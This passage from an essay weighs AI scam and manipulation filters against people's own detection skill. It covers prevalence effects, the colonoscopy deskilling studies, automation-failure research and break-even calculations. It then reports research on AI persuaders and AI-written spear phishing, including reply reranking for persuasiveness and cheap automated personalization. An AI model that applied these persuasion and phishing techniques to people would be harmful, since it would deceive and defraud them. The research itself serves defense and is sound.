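A later attempt to replicate this effect failed. Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails, and more of them, with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The groups did not differ significantly in miss rates, threshold for suspicion, or ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because people at the 1% rate see so few attacks that a real difference can easily go undetected.

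Researchers can't easily test people at realistically low attack rates. Showing each person 20 attacks at a rate of 1% would take 2,000 emails, or more than five and a half hours at ten seconds each. Many studies therefore use far more phishing than people meet in real life. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, half of the emails were phishing, which the paper lists as a limitation.

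The evidence is stronger for visual search, where people look for a target in a picture. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. They also made fewer false alarms at the lower rate (0.4% of pictures without a target, compared with 2%). These averages give a d′, a measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets, of about 2.3 when targets are common and 2.4 when they are rare. So people could tell them apart about as well at both rates, but were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. If the same is true of email, the teacher would still have her skill and would probably start using it again once she expects manipulation.

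Some training doesn't seem to stop people from missing a larger share of targets when targets are less common. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, people missed 29% of targets when half of the comparisons contained one and 13% when targets were more common. The trainees' miss rates did not differ significantly from those of novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

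Rarity might also have the opposite effect, making people too suspicious. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) cites experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare. The experiments didn't involve phishing, but Steves and colleagues think the finding could plausibly apply to it. If it does, the teacher might start to suspect genuine emails from her accountant because she rarely sees phishing.

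### What reduces the prevalence effect

Becker and colleagues review many remedies that failed. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the effect. Showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at didn't help, and making them wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect. That last result is discouraging for assistants that rely on a pause to make people more careful.

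Adding targets worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, but only 10% of the displays contained one. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T and told the students afterward where it was. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed rare.

The benefit was larger for the kind of target that appeared more often in the extra displays, and it seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback alone. This supports the proposal to add test messages to the teacher's inbox, but tests that use false deadlines may do little to help her notice flattery. The benefit may also disappear if the tests stop, because she would again see very little manipulation.

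### Can a filter leave people worse protected?

In the earlier example, the teacher received 100 manipulative messages among 10,000, and her filter removed 95 of them along with about 50 honest ones. That leaves 5 among 9,855, so the share of manipulative messages falls from one in 100 to about one in 2,000. That rate is far below the lowest that Sawyer and Hancock tested. If their curve extends to rates that low, she might miss all five.

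She would still be safer than without the filter, because on her own she would miss 40 of the 100. But this isn't true of every filter. Suppose the filter stops a share H of manipulative messages, and without it she would catch a share c. To be as safe as she was before, she has to catch at least this share of the manipulation that gets through:

c′ = 1 − (1 − c) / (1 − H)

If she catches 60% on her own (c) and the filter stops only 45%, c′ is 27%. She would be better off without the filter if it made her so relaxed that she caught less than 27% of what it let through. With a filter that stops 95%, c′ is negative, so she is safer even if she catches nothing herself.

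The formula applies only to messages that go through the filter. If the filter has made her less careful in general, she could be worse off on her landline or at her front door.

A user's detection rate with the filter on doesn't reliably show whether they have lost skill, because the few phishing emails that get through are probably the most convincing ones. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* reports that people were least accurate on the phishing emails that most resembled genuine ones. A user could go from catching 60% to catching 30% just because the filter had removed the easy cases. To measure deskilling, researchers have to compare people who have used the filter with people who haven't, testing both on the same kind of message.

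### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from medicine, where researchers have compared doctors' unaided work before and after they started using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

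Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

If AI caused this fall, it probably wasn't because the doctors forgot how to find adenomas. They were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time in a 27-year career. The prevalence effect can't explain the fall either, because the software marks growths without removing them, so growths were no rarer than before.

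Complacency is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI assistance, and another in which doctors reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. But the Polish doctors could see whether the software was marking anything, so they presumably knew when it was off. If complacency caused the fall in detection, it had become a habit that continued on days without AI.

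### Other explanations for the fall

The study was observational, and other things besides the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which allowed the four centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

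The results with AI also suggest that something other than deskilling lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when they used AI, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Deskilling could have canceled out the software's benefit, but a heavier workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

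The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell by only 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Centers with higher initial rates had larger falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas matter more to patients, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

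The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI arrived. In a reply to letters about the study, they call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could have contributed. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter.

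If the effect is real, it also affects how researchers should evaluate filters. Within the second period, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but using AI may have lowered the 22.4% figure. Similarly, a company could switch off its scam filter for a day and credit the filter with preventing all the additional scams its customers fall for. Some of those customers might have avoided the scams if they had never used the filter.

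### Studies that found no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally after the doctors had stopped using it altogether. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimeters across.

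| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved significantly while using AI. Neither they nor the more experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone.

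This would fit complacency better than forgetting, but the study can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. Three of the less experienced doctors also did at most 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. And if the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small growths, a measure that excludes growths under 5 millimeters might not detect the same problem.

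A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept them. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers say these doctors may even have learned from the AI. But doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that this could hide a loss of skill.

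Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm deskilling and that there is no established solution to it. The colonoscopy results are a reason to check for complacency in people who use filters, but they are too inconsistent to predict how much a filter would harm its users. They are also weak evidence about people who hardly ever practice, because the doctors still examined every part of the bowel themselves.

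### Testing people who use a filter for a year

None of these studies tested people who had used a scam or manipulation filter for a long time. The month-long study by Rani and colleagues came closer to the teacher's situation, but it tested a fact-checking chatbot and had no comparison group without AI.

Google's Scam Detection for phone calls offers one way to run a direct test, because it is off by default. It only flags calls, so it wouldn't reduce practice as much as a filter that deletes messages, but researchers could add a blocking version for the study. They could recruit people who have never used either tool and help a random half to turn on the blocking version. After a year, everyone would judge new recorded calls, and different parts of the test would separate the four mechanisms:

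- **Lack of practice:** Everyone judges calls without the filter, half of them scams. If filter users have a lower d′ even though scams are common and they know that nothing is protecting them, they have probably lost skill.
- **Prevalence effect:** They judge similar calls over several weeks, with scams making up only 1%. The researchers measure how many more they miss.
- **Complacency:** The researchers tell a random half that a filter has already checked the calls, although it hasn't, and see whether those people miss more. They explain the deception afterward.
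- **Risk compensation:** With participants' consent, the researchers record how often they answer calls from unknown numbers and pay new recipients during the year.

They would then turn the filter off for a month and repeat the tests to see which effects faded. A third group could use a filter that lets them hear what it blocked and explains why, to test whether explanations prevent the loss of detection skill.

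Like the proposed trial of Socratic assistants, this one would need about 390 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. But many people would probably turn the filter off. If only half of those the researchers helped kept using it, the average difference between the groups would shrink to 0.1 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 1,570 people per group.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

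People who favor filtering can reply that many users have little skill to lose. *Gone Phishin'* (Kasprzak, 2016) describes a Carnegie Mellon study that showed participants information about phishing and then asked them to judge 38 emails, half of them phishing. On average, participants recognized just over half of the phishing emails. Random guessing would also catch about half, though it would flag half of the legitimate emails too.

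A filter may be worth using even if it erodes detection skill. Suppose a year with the filter reduces the share of manipulative messages that the teacher catches on her own from 60% to 50%. She then misses 50 out of 100 where the filter doesn't run, up from 40, but at most 5 out of 100 where it does. She therefore misses fewer overall than before if more than about 22% of manipulative messages go through the filter.

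*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI significantly increased detection for doctors of all skill levels. A patient whose doctor always has working AI may reasonably care more about this improvement than about how well the doctor would do without AI.

It isn't safe to assume that a filter's labels will teach people much, though supporters of filters also argue that seeing a marked example of every tactic the filter finds might give a user more useful practice than she would get alone. Pedersen and colleagues predicted that the benefit of AI would last after its removal. But their less experienced doctors showed no significant lasting improvement, even after an average of 93 colonoscopies each with AI marking suspicious growths on the screen. The phishing warnings that listed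 reasons for suspicion also protected people little better than short ones. A filter that silently deletes messages can't teach through labels at all.

The more general reply is that people give up skills all the time and are often right to. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, distinguish deferring to AI when it is wrong from what they call skill reallocation, in which people practice a task less because a tool does it reliably, and can give their attention to something else. A doctor who no longer has to watch so closely for every small growth could concentrate on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about the growths she finds. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. They therefore recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate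 checks of how well doctors perform with and without it.

Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to calculators and autopilot, but a pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the plane immediately, whereas someone whose calculator breaks can usually wait for another one. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite aviation research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual skills.

The teacher can safely forget how to inspect a web address if her software does it reliably. But if a manipulative message gets through on Thursday afternoon, she may have only until six o'clock to decide. So she should keep practicing a few quick checks that don't need the assistant, such as ringing the number on her bank card.

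## When the filter fails, is evaded or is absent

The teacher needs those quick checks whenever her filter isn't protecting her, which can happen in at least five ways.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would she notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A miss | The chatbot asks after her grandson and mentions the fund in passing, and the filter takes this for small talk | No, because it looks like any other message |
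| A false correction | Her pension provider writes that she must choose an option by Friday, and the filter mistakes this for a pressure tactic and removes the date | Probably only after Friday |
| An outage or expired subscription | Her bank card expires in May, so her payment to the filter company fails and the filter stops | Only if a notice appears |
| A channel the filter can't see | The "fund manager" rings her landline or knocks on her door | Yes, if she remembers what the filter covers |
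| An attacker who adapts | A scammer who stops getting replies changes his messages until people answer again | No |

Detectors also tend to do worse in use than in testing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried nine models for AI Watchdog and chose the one that agreed with their script most often, 92% of the time. During the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%. Some of the disagreements weren't mistakes, because the chatbot didn't always follow the script. But each model had judged only 90 turns in testing, and the best of nine scores on a short test is partly luck.

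Attackers can widen this gap by changing what they send, so a filter's score on last year's scams may not predict how well it catches this year's. In *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate defenses against messages generated with different models and strategies.

### Why failures hurt more when automation is good

Engineers met a similar problem in factories and power stations long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest of it harder. Operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. They take over only when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than people who run the plant by hand.

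Watching for failures is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

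An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks context. Bainbridge notes that people who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing. The teacher would lack this context if her filter deleted two pushy messages from the fund on Monday and Tuesday, then missed a polite one on Thursday. Without the filter, she would have seen all three and might have wondered why the fund was so keen.

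Automation can hide a fault as it develops, because the control system keeps correcting for it until it no longer can. A rewriting filter could do the same with the investment chatbot. If the chatbot became more insistent each day and the filter removed the added pressure, the teacher would see two weeks of equally calm messages.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Her paper draws on industrial experience and other people's studies and doesn't measure the size of these effects.

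### Experiments on automation failure

Researchers have since tested whether more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a 2014 meta-analysis by members of the same group. It combined 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation (DOA).

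In the meta-analysis, the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance, which can run from −1 to 1, averaged 0.51 across 16 studies of normal operation. In nine studies where the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, it averaged −0.34, so people who had been using more automation tended to do worse.

The evidence on breakdowns is fairly weak. The effect was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.03), but the more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.06. The ranks show only the direction of the effect, so nobody can use them to predict how many more scams the teacher would fall for. In 14 of the 18 studies, the participants were students.

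The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analyzing information to choosing what to do. Six studies made this comparison, and the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so this result needs more evidence.

If the finding holds, it favors flags over blocks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* ranks systems by how much they do for the operator. An alarm that identifies the problem ranks above a general alarm, and a system that also recommends a response ranks higher still. A flag is much like an alarm. A block is harder to rank because it selects information, which counts as the earliest stage of automation, but deleting a message also determines what the teacher will do about it.

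In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) asked 204 students to stop aircraft from passing too close to each other in an air traffic control simulation. For half of the students, the software worked somewhat like a flag, highlighting pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and leaving the students to decide whether to act. For the other half, it worked somewhat like a block, moving one of the aircraft itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, and students with the highlighting dealt with those conflicts faster.

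The software also highlighted pairs that would have passed safely, so those students had to keep using their own judgment. A flag that is sometimes wrong might keep the teacher in practice in the same way, as long as she doesn't start ignoring it.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant and found no support for the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test, because a valve in the simulated plant failed while the software that guided the operators kept working. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them more out of touch.

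In another exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubt that researchers can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in them. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex settings "remains ambiguous". The teacher probably has more in common with the students than with a nuclear crew, since she has no professional training and no colleagues in the room. But none of these people faced an opponent trying to get past the automation.

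### When the assistant is wrong

When a filter misses a scam, the teacher gets no help. A false correction can be worse, because it gives her a reason to believe something untrue.

In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, about 100 people used a decision aid that was right 80% of the time. They were slower and less accurate when it was wrong than when it was right. They may have slowed down because they noticed a problem, but if so, noticing didn't fully protect them. This comparison can't show whether they would have done better without the aid.

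Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a wearable fact-checker's mistaken corrections could turn people away from accurate information. Their own detector flagged about a fifth of the turns where they had planned no manipulation. A filter that rewrote messages at the same rate would alter roughly 2,000 of the 9,900 honest messages in the teacher's inbox.

### How much can arrive unfiltered?

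A filter can protect people well when it works and still leave them worse off overall if enough manipulation reaches them by other routes. The invented figures below show how to find the point where this happens.

Suppose manipulators make 1,000 attempts on people who have never used a filter. These people resist 80% of the attempts, so 200 succeed. Another group faces the same number of attempts but uses a filter that stops 95% of them. Relying on the filter has made this group less careful, so they resist only half of the 50 attempts that reach them, and 25 succeed. With the filter off, all 1,000 attempts would reach them and 500 would succeed.

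If a share s of the attempts arrives unfiltered, the number that succeed against the filter users is

25(1 − s) + 500s

This is more than 200 when s is above about 37%. In general, the break-even share is

s = [f₀/f₁ − (1 − H)] / H

where f₀ is the share of attempts that succeed against people who have never had a filter, f₁ is the share that succeed against filter users once an attempt reaches them, and H is the share that the filter stops. If f₁ is no higher than f₀, the filter users are never worse off. The table shows the break-even share for different filters and users, with f₀ fixed at 20%.

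| Filter users resist | Filter stops 80% | Filter stops 95% | Filter stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of what reaches them | 25% | 37% | 39% |
| 60% | 38% | 47% | 49% |
| 70% | 58% | 65% | 66% |

Once the filter is good, the break-even point depends much more on the users than on further improvements to the filter. Improving the filter from 95% to 99% raises the break-even point by less than three percentage points, while it rises from 37% to 65% if users resist 70% of attempts instead of 50%.

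Nobody has measured how well people resist manipulation after years with a filter, and the 50% figure may be too pessimistic. The Polish doctors' adenoma detection fell by about a fifth after AI was introduced, though the AI may not have been the cause. If the teacher's resistance fell by the same proportion, from 80% to 63%, the break-even share would be about 52%. Someone who does nearly everything on one protected phone is unlikely to reach that share, but someone who gets most of her calls on a landline might.

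### What the average hides

Manipulators can raise the share of attempts that arrive unfiltered, which the calculation treats as a matter of chance. If 10% of attempts arrive unfiltered, about 73 of the 1,000 succeed against filter users. If scammers notice that their messages aren't working and switch to phone calls until 60% arrive unfiltered, 310 succeed. Filter users are then worse off than people who never had a filter, even though the filter works as well as before.

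Manipulators can also exploit tiredness. In the air traffic experiment, students resolved fewer of the conflicts the software missed when they were more tired or had a higher workload than usual. A scammer can ring in the evening, or keep the teacher talking until she is tired.

Counting successful attempts also treats a $100 loss and a $20,000 loss as equal. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 attempts are messages that would each cost the victim $100, and 50 are phone calls that would each cost $20,000. Only the messages go through the filter.

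People without a filter fall for 190 messages and 10 calls, and lose $219,000 in total. Filter users fall for about 24 messages and 25 calls, and lose about $502,000. The filter cuts successful attempts by three quarters, but losses more than double, even though only 5% of attempts arrive unfiltered.

A shared filter can also fail for everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 customers each face one fraud attempt a day. Over 100 days, including a one-day outage, 2,975 attempts succeed, compared with 20,000 among 1,000 people without a filter. But 500 of the 2,975 succeed on the day of the outage. A bank that can trace 250 suspicious payments a day could handle the steady 200 a day from people without a filter, but not 500 at once.

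The same can happen without an outage. A scam message that gets past the filter on one customer's phone will probably get past it on the others too. People judging for themselves make different mistakes, so some of them are likely to recognize the scam and warn the rest.

### Planning for failure

When a filter stops working, it can fail open and let everything through, or fail closed and hold everything until it recovers. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. Holding a payment to a new recipient for a few hours is usually both, so payment checks should normally fail closed.

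When a message filter stops working, it should normally let messages through. If the teacher receives 1,000 messages a month and 10 are manipulative, a six-hour outage affects about eight messages, with roughly a one-in-twelve chance that one of them is manipulative. Blocking messages during the outage would delay all eight, perhaps including a warning from her daughter. Blocking them because her subscription had expired would be even worse, because the company would in effect be withholding her mail until she paid.

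The user also needs to know when her filter is down. Bainbridge writes that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and that operators may need "alarms on alarms". The teacher's phone could check every few minutes that the filter is responding, and put a red bar across her inbox if it isn't. The notice shouldn't be a message with a link to renew her subscription, because a scammer could send an identical one. These checks can detect an outage but not a message the filter should have caught, because the filter still appears to be working normally.

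Knowing about a failure may not be enough to make up for the lost help. *Under pressure* describes an experiment in which a simulated automated car failed either silently or explicitly. After both kinds of failure, drivers who took over steered less steadily than the automation had, although all but one controlled their speed safely. This isn't evidence of lost skill, because people may steer less steadily than the software anyway. In the invented example, if a notice raised resistance from 50% to 70%, it would cut successful attempts during an outage from 500 to 300. That is still more than the 200 among people who never had a filter.

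Practice without the filter could help with every kind of lapse except a false correction. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. The teacher's daughter could occasionally ring her mother pretending to be a fund manager, so that her mother gets used to hanging up and calling back on a number she already has.

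Bainbridge also warns against making automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A filter company therefore shouldn't let real scams through to keep its users alert.

Whether practice is a better investment than a stronger filter depends on how much manipulation arrives unfiltered. The table continues the invented example.

| Share arriving unfiltered | Successes per 1,000 with no change | Filter improved from 95% to 99% | Users' resistance improved from 50% to 70% |
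|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 30 | 29 |
| 20% | 120 | 104 | 72 |

The two improvements are about equally useful at 5%, but the one from practice is much more useful at 20%. It may be harder to achieve, though, since few employees finished their phishing lessons.

A second, independent check limits the damage when both the filter and the user fail. Suppose the bank stops 80% of the payments that deceived customers try to make. During an outage, successful attempts against filter users fall from 500 to 100. Successful attempts against people without a filter also fall, from 200 to 40. Because both numbers fall by the same proportion, the break-even share stays at 37%, and the check doesn't make the filter a better choice.

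The bank's check also works no matter how the scammer reached the customer, including by landline or at the front door. But it must fail for different reasons than the filter. If their failures are independent, only 1% of filtered attempts (5% × 20%) would get past both, even if the customer resisted none of them. If they share a language model and the same messages fool both, as many as 5% could get through. A bank that examines the recipient's account avoids this problem because its decision doesn't depend on the scam's wording.

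A second check should be something simple that doesn't repeat the filter's work, such as the teacher ringing her daughter before a large payment. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

A payment check can't restore the date that the filter removed from her pension letter. She needs another copy of the message for that. If the provider also sends important deadlines by post, she will have a paper version that the filter can't alter.

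## Whether human judgment can keep pace with AI persuaders

Practice will help the teacher only as long as trained people can resist the chatbots they meet. Some people who favor filtering doubt that training will be enough for long. A well-trained person might see through this year's investment chatbot, but next year's will be more persuasive, and her judgment will be about the same.

Their argument that boosting must lose has three premises:

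- AI persuaders keep getting better as developers build larger models and train them more skillfully.
- People's ability to resist persuasion hardly improves, even with training.
- Someone who can't match a persuader's skill will end up doing what the persuader wants.

If all three claims are true, each new generation of models makes boosting less useful, until training people is no better than doing nothing. The claim that AI persuaders are improving has the strongest evidence, and the claim that people have to match a persuader's skill is the easiest to dispute.

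### Three meanings of superhuman persuasion

Superhuman persuasion can mean at least three things:

| Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Better than the best human | The AI changes people's minds more than any human expert does under the same conditions |
| Effective on nearly anyone | The AI moves almost everyone it talks to, including people with good reasons to disagree |
| Irresistible | People give in even when they are prepared, know what the AI wants and have a lot to lose |

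The best salesperson in the world still fails with many customers, so an AI could be somewhat better and fail with many too.

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic.

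| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three returned for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did one point better afterward, which was not a significant improvement.

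In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

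These results show that AI can be more persuasive than the best humans tested, at least in text conversations between strangers, but not that it can persuade nearly anyone. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. About half of those who talked to the AI therefore still didn't support the proposal, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Nobody trained or warned the participants, so the experiments can't show whether AI is irresistible. In the romance-scam experiment described earlier, more than half didn't comply with the AI's request, even after seven days of conversation.

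### How fast AI persuaders are improving

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults, across 707 political issues.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
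| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Making models larger is a slow way to make them more persuasive. If C₁ and C₂ are the old and new amounts of computing power, the expected gain in points is

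1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

A gain of ten points would therefore take about two million times as much computing power. Changes in post-training, which developers do after a model's initial training, can take much less. In one method, a chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, and a second model picks the one it predicts will change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o, so a scammer may not need a leading company's best model.

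The AI's advantage over experts seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. In the 2026 experiments, it sent messages averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points.

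Across the groups of persuaders, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that pattern continued, gaining another four points would take about 114 claims per conversation. The AI already sends nearly 1,800 words in a typical conversation, and people can read only so much. Persuaders may therefore gain less from adding claims, though they could still get better at choosing them.

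Comparing the two studies also suggests that AI persuaders are improving gradually. Models told to rely on facts moved people by an average of 10.6 points in the 2025 study, and newer models using the same strategy moved them by about 13 points in 2026. The studies used different issues and comparison groups, so even this modest gain is uncertain.

### AI-written spear phishing

Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested it on 7,741 university employees during a phishing awareness program, with their emails set to bypass the spam filter. For 3,310 employees, software searched the web for each person's email address, and language models running on the researchers' own computers used the results to write a profile and an email. For another 100, a researcher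 spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email. The remaining employees got a generic email.

About 10% of employees clicked on the AI's personalized emails, 24% on the researcher's and 4% on the generic ones. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost triples the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to people with no public information online, who might behave differently. Among people with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the subgroup and the email. Personalization may therefore have come closer to doubling the click rate.

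The researcher wrote more effective emails than these AI models, but took almost 12 hours to write 100 of them. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. At that price, a scammer can research people who were never worth the trouble before, such as a retired teacher with a modest pension.

Other comparisons put AI closer to human experts or ahead of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports click rates of 54% for AI-written emails, 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary scam emails. The study had only 101 people in four groups, so the true difference between the AI and the experts could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction.

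According to SecurityWeek, the security company Hoxhunt found that its AI was 31% less effective at phishing than its human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Relative to the experts, the AI's effectiveness rose by about 80%. But Hoxhunt replaced a single prompt with more elaborate AI agents during that time, so the rise doesn't come from better models alone. Hoxhunt also sells training against phishing, which gives it a reason to emphasize the threat.

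Personal details help a scammer only if they fit. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 US workers to rate emails that they knew were simulated phishing. The emails used four levels of detail, from the person's workplace alone up to a coworker's name and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The investment chatbot is less likely to make these mistakes, because the teacher told it her grandchildren's names herself.

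### Whether people's resistance is fixed

The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about whether people can learn to resist persuasion, because the researchers didn't train the people they were trying to persuade. The coached debaters didn't become as persuasive as the AI, but they were practicing persuasion, which is a different skill from resisting it.

Some evidence gives reason for pessimism. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Training might help, but the benefits of prebunking fade without refreshers.

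The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among people who knew less (7.0 points). Knowledge may offer some protection against whatever makes AI especially persuasive, or well-informed people may hold firmer views.

Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* reports that its behavior-based training still protects people against AI-written spear phishing. However, the company is evaluating its own product, and people who keep up with training may be more careful to begin with.

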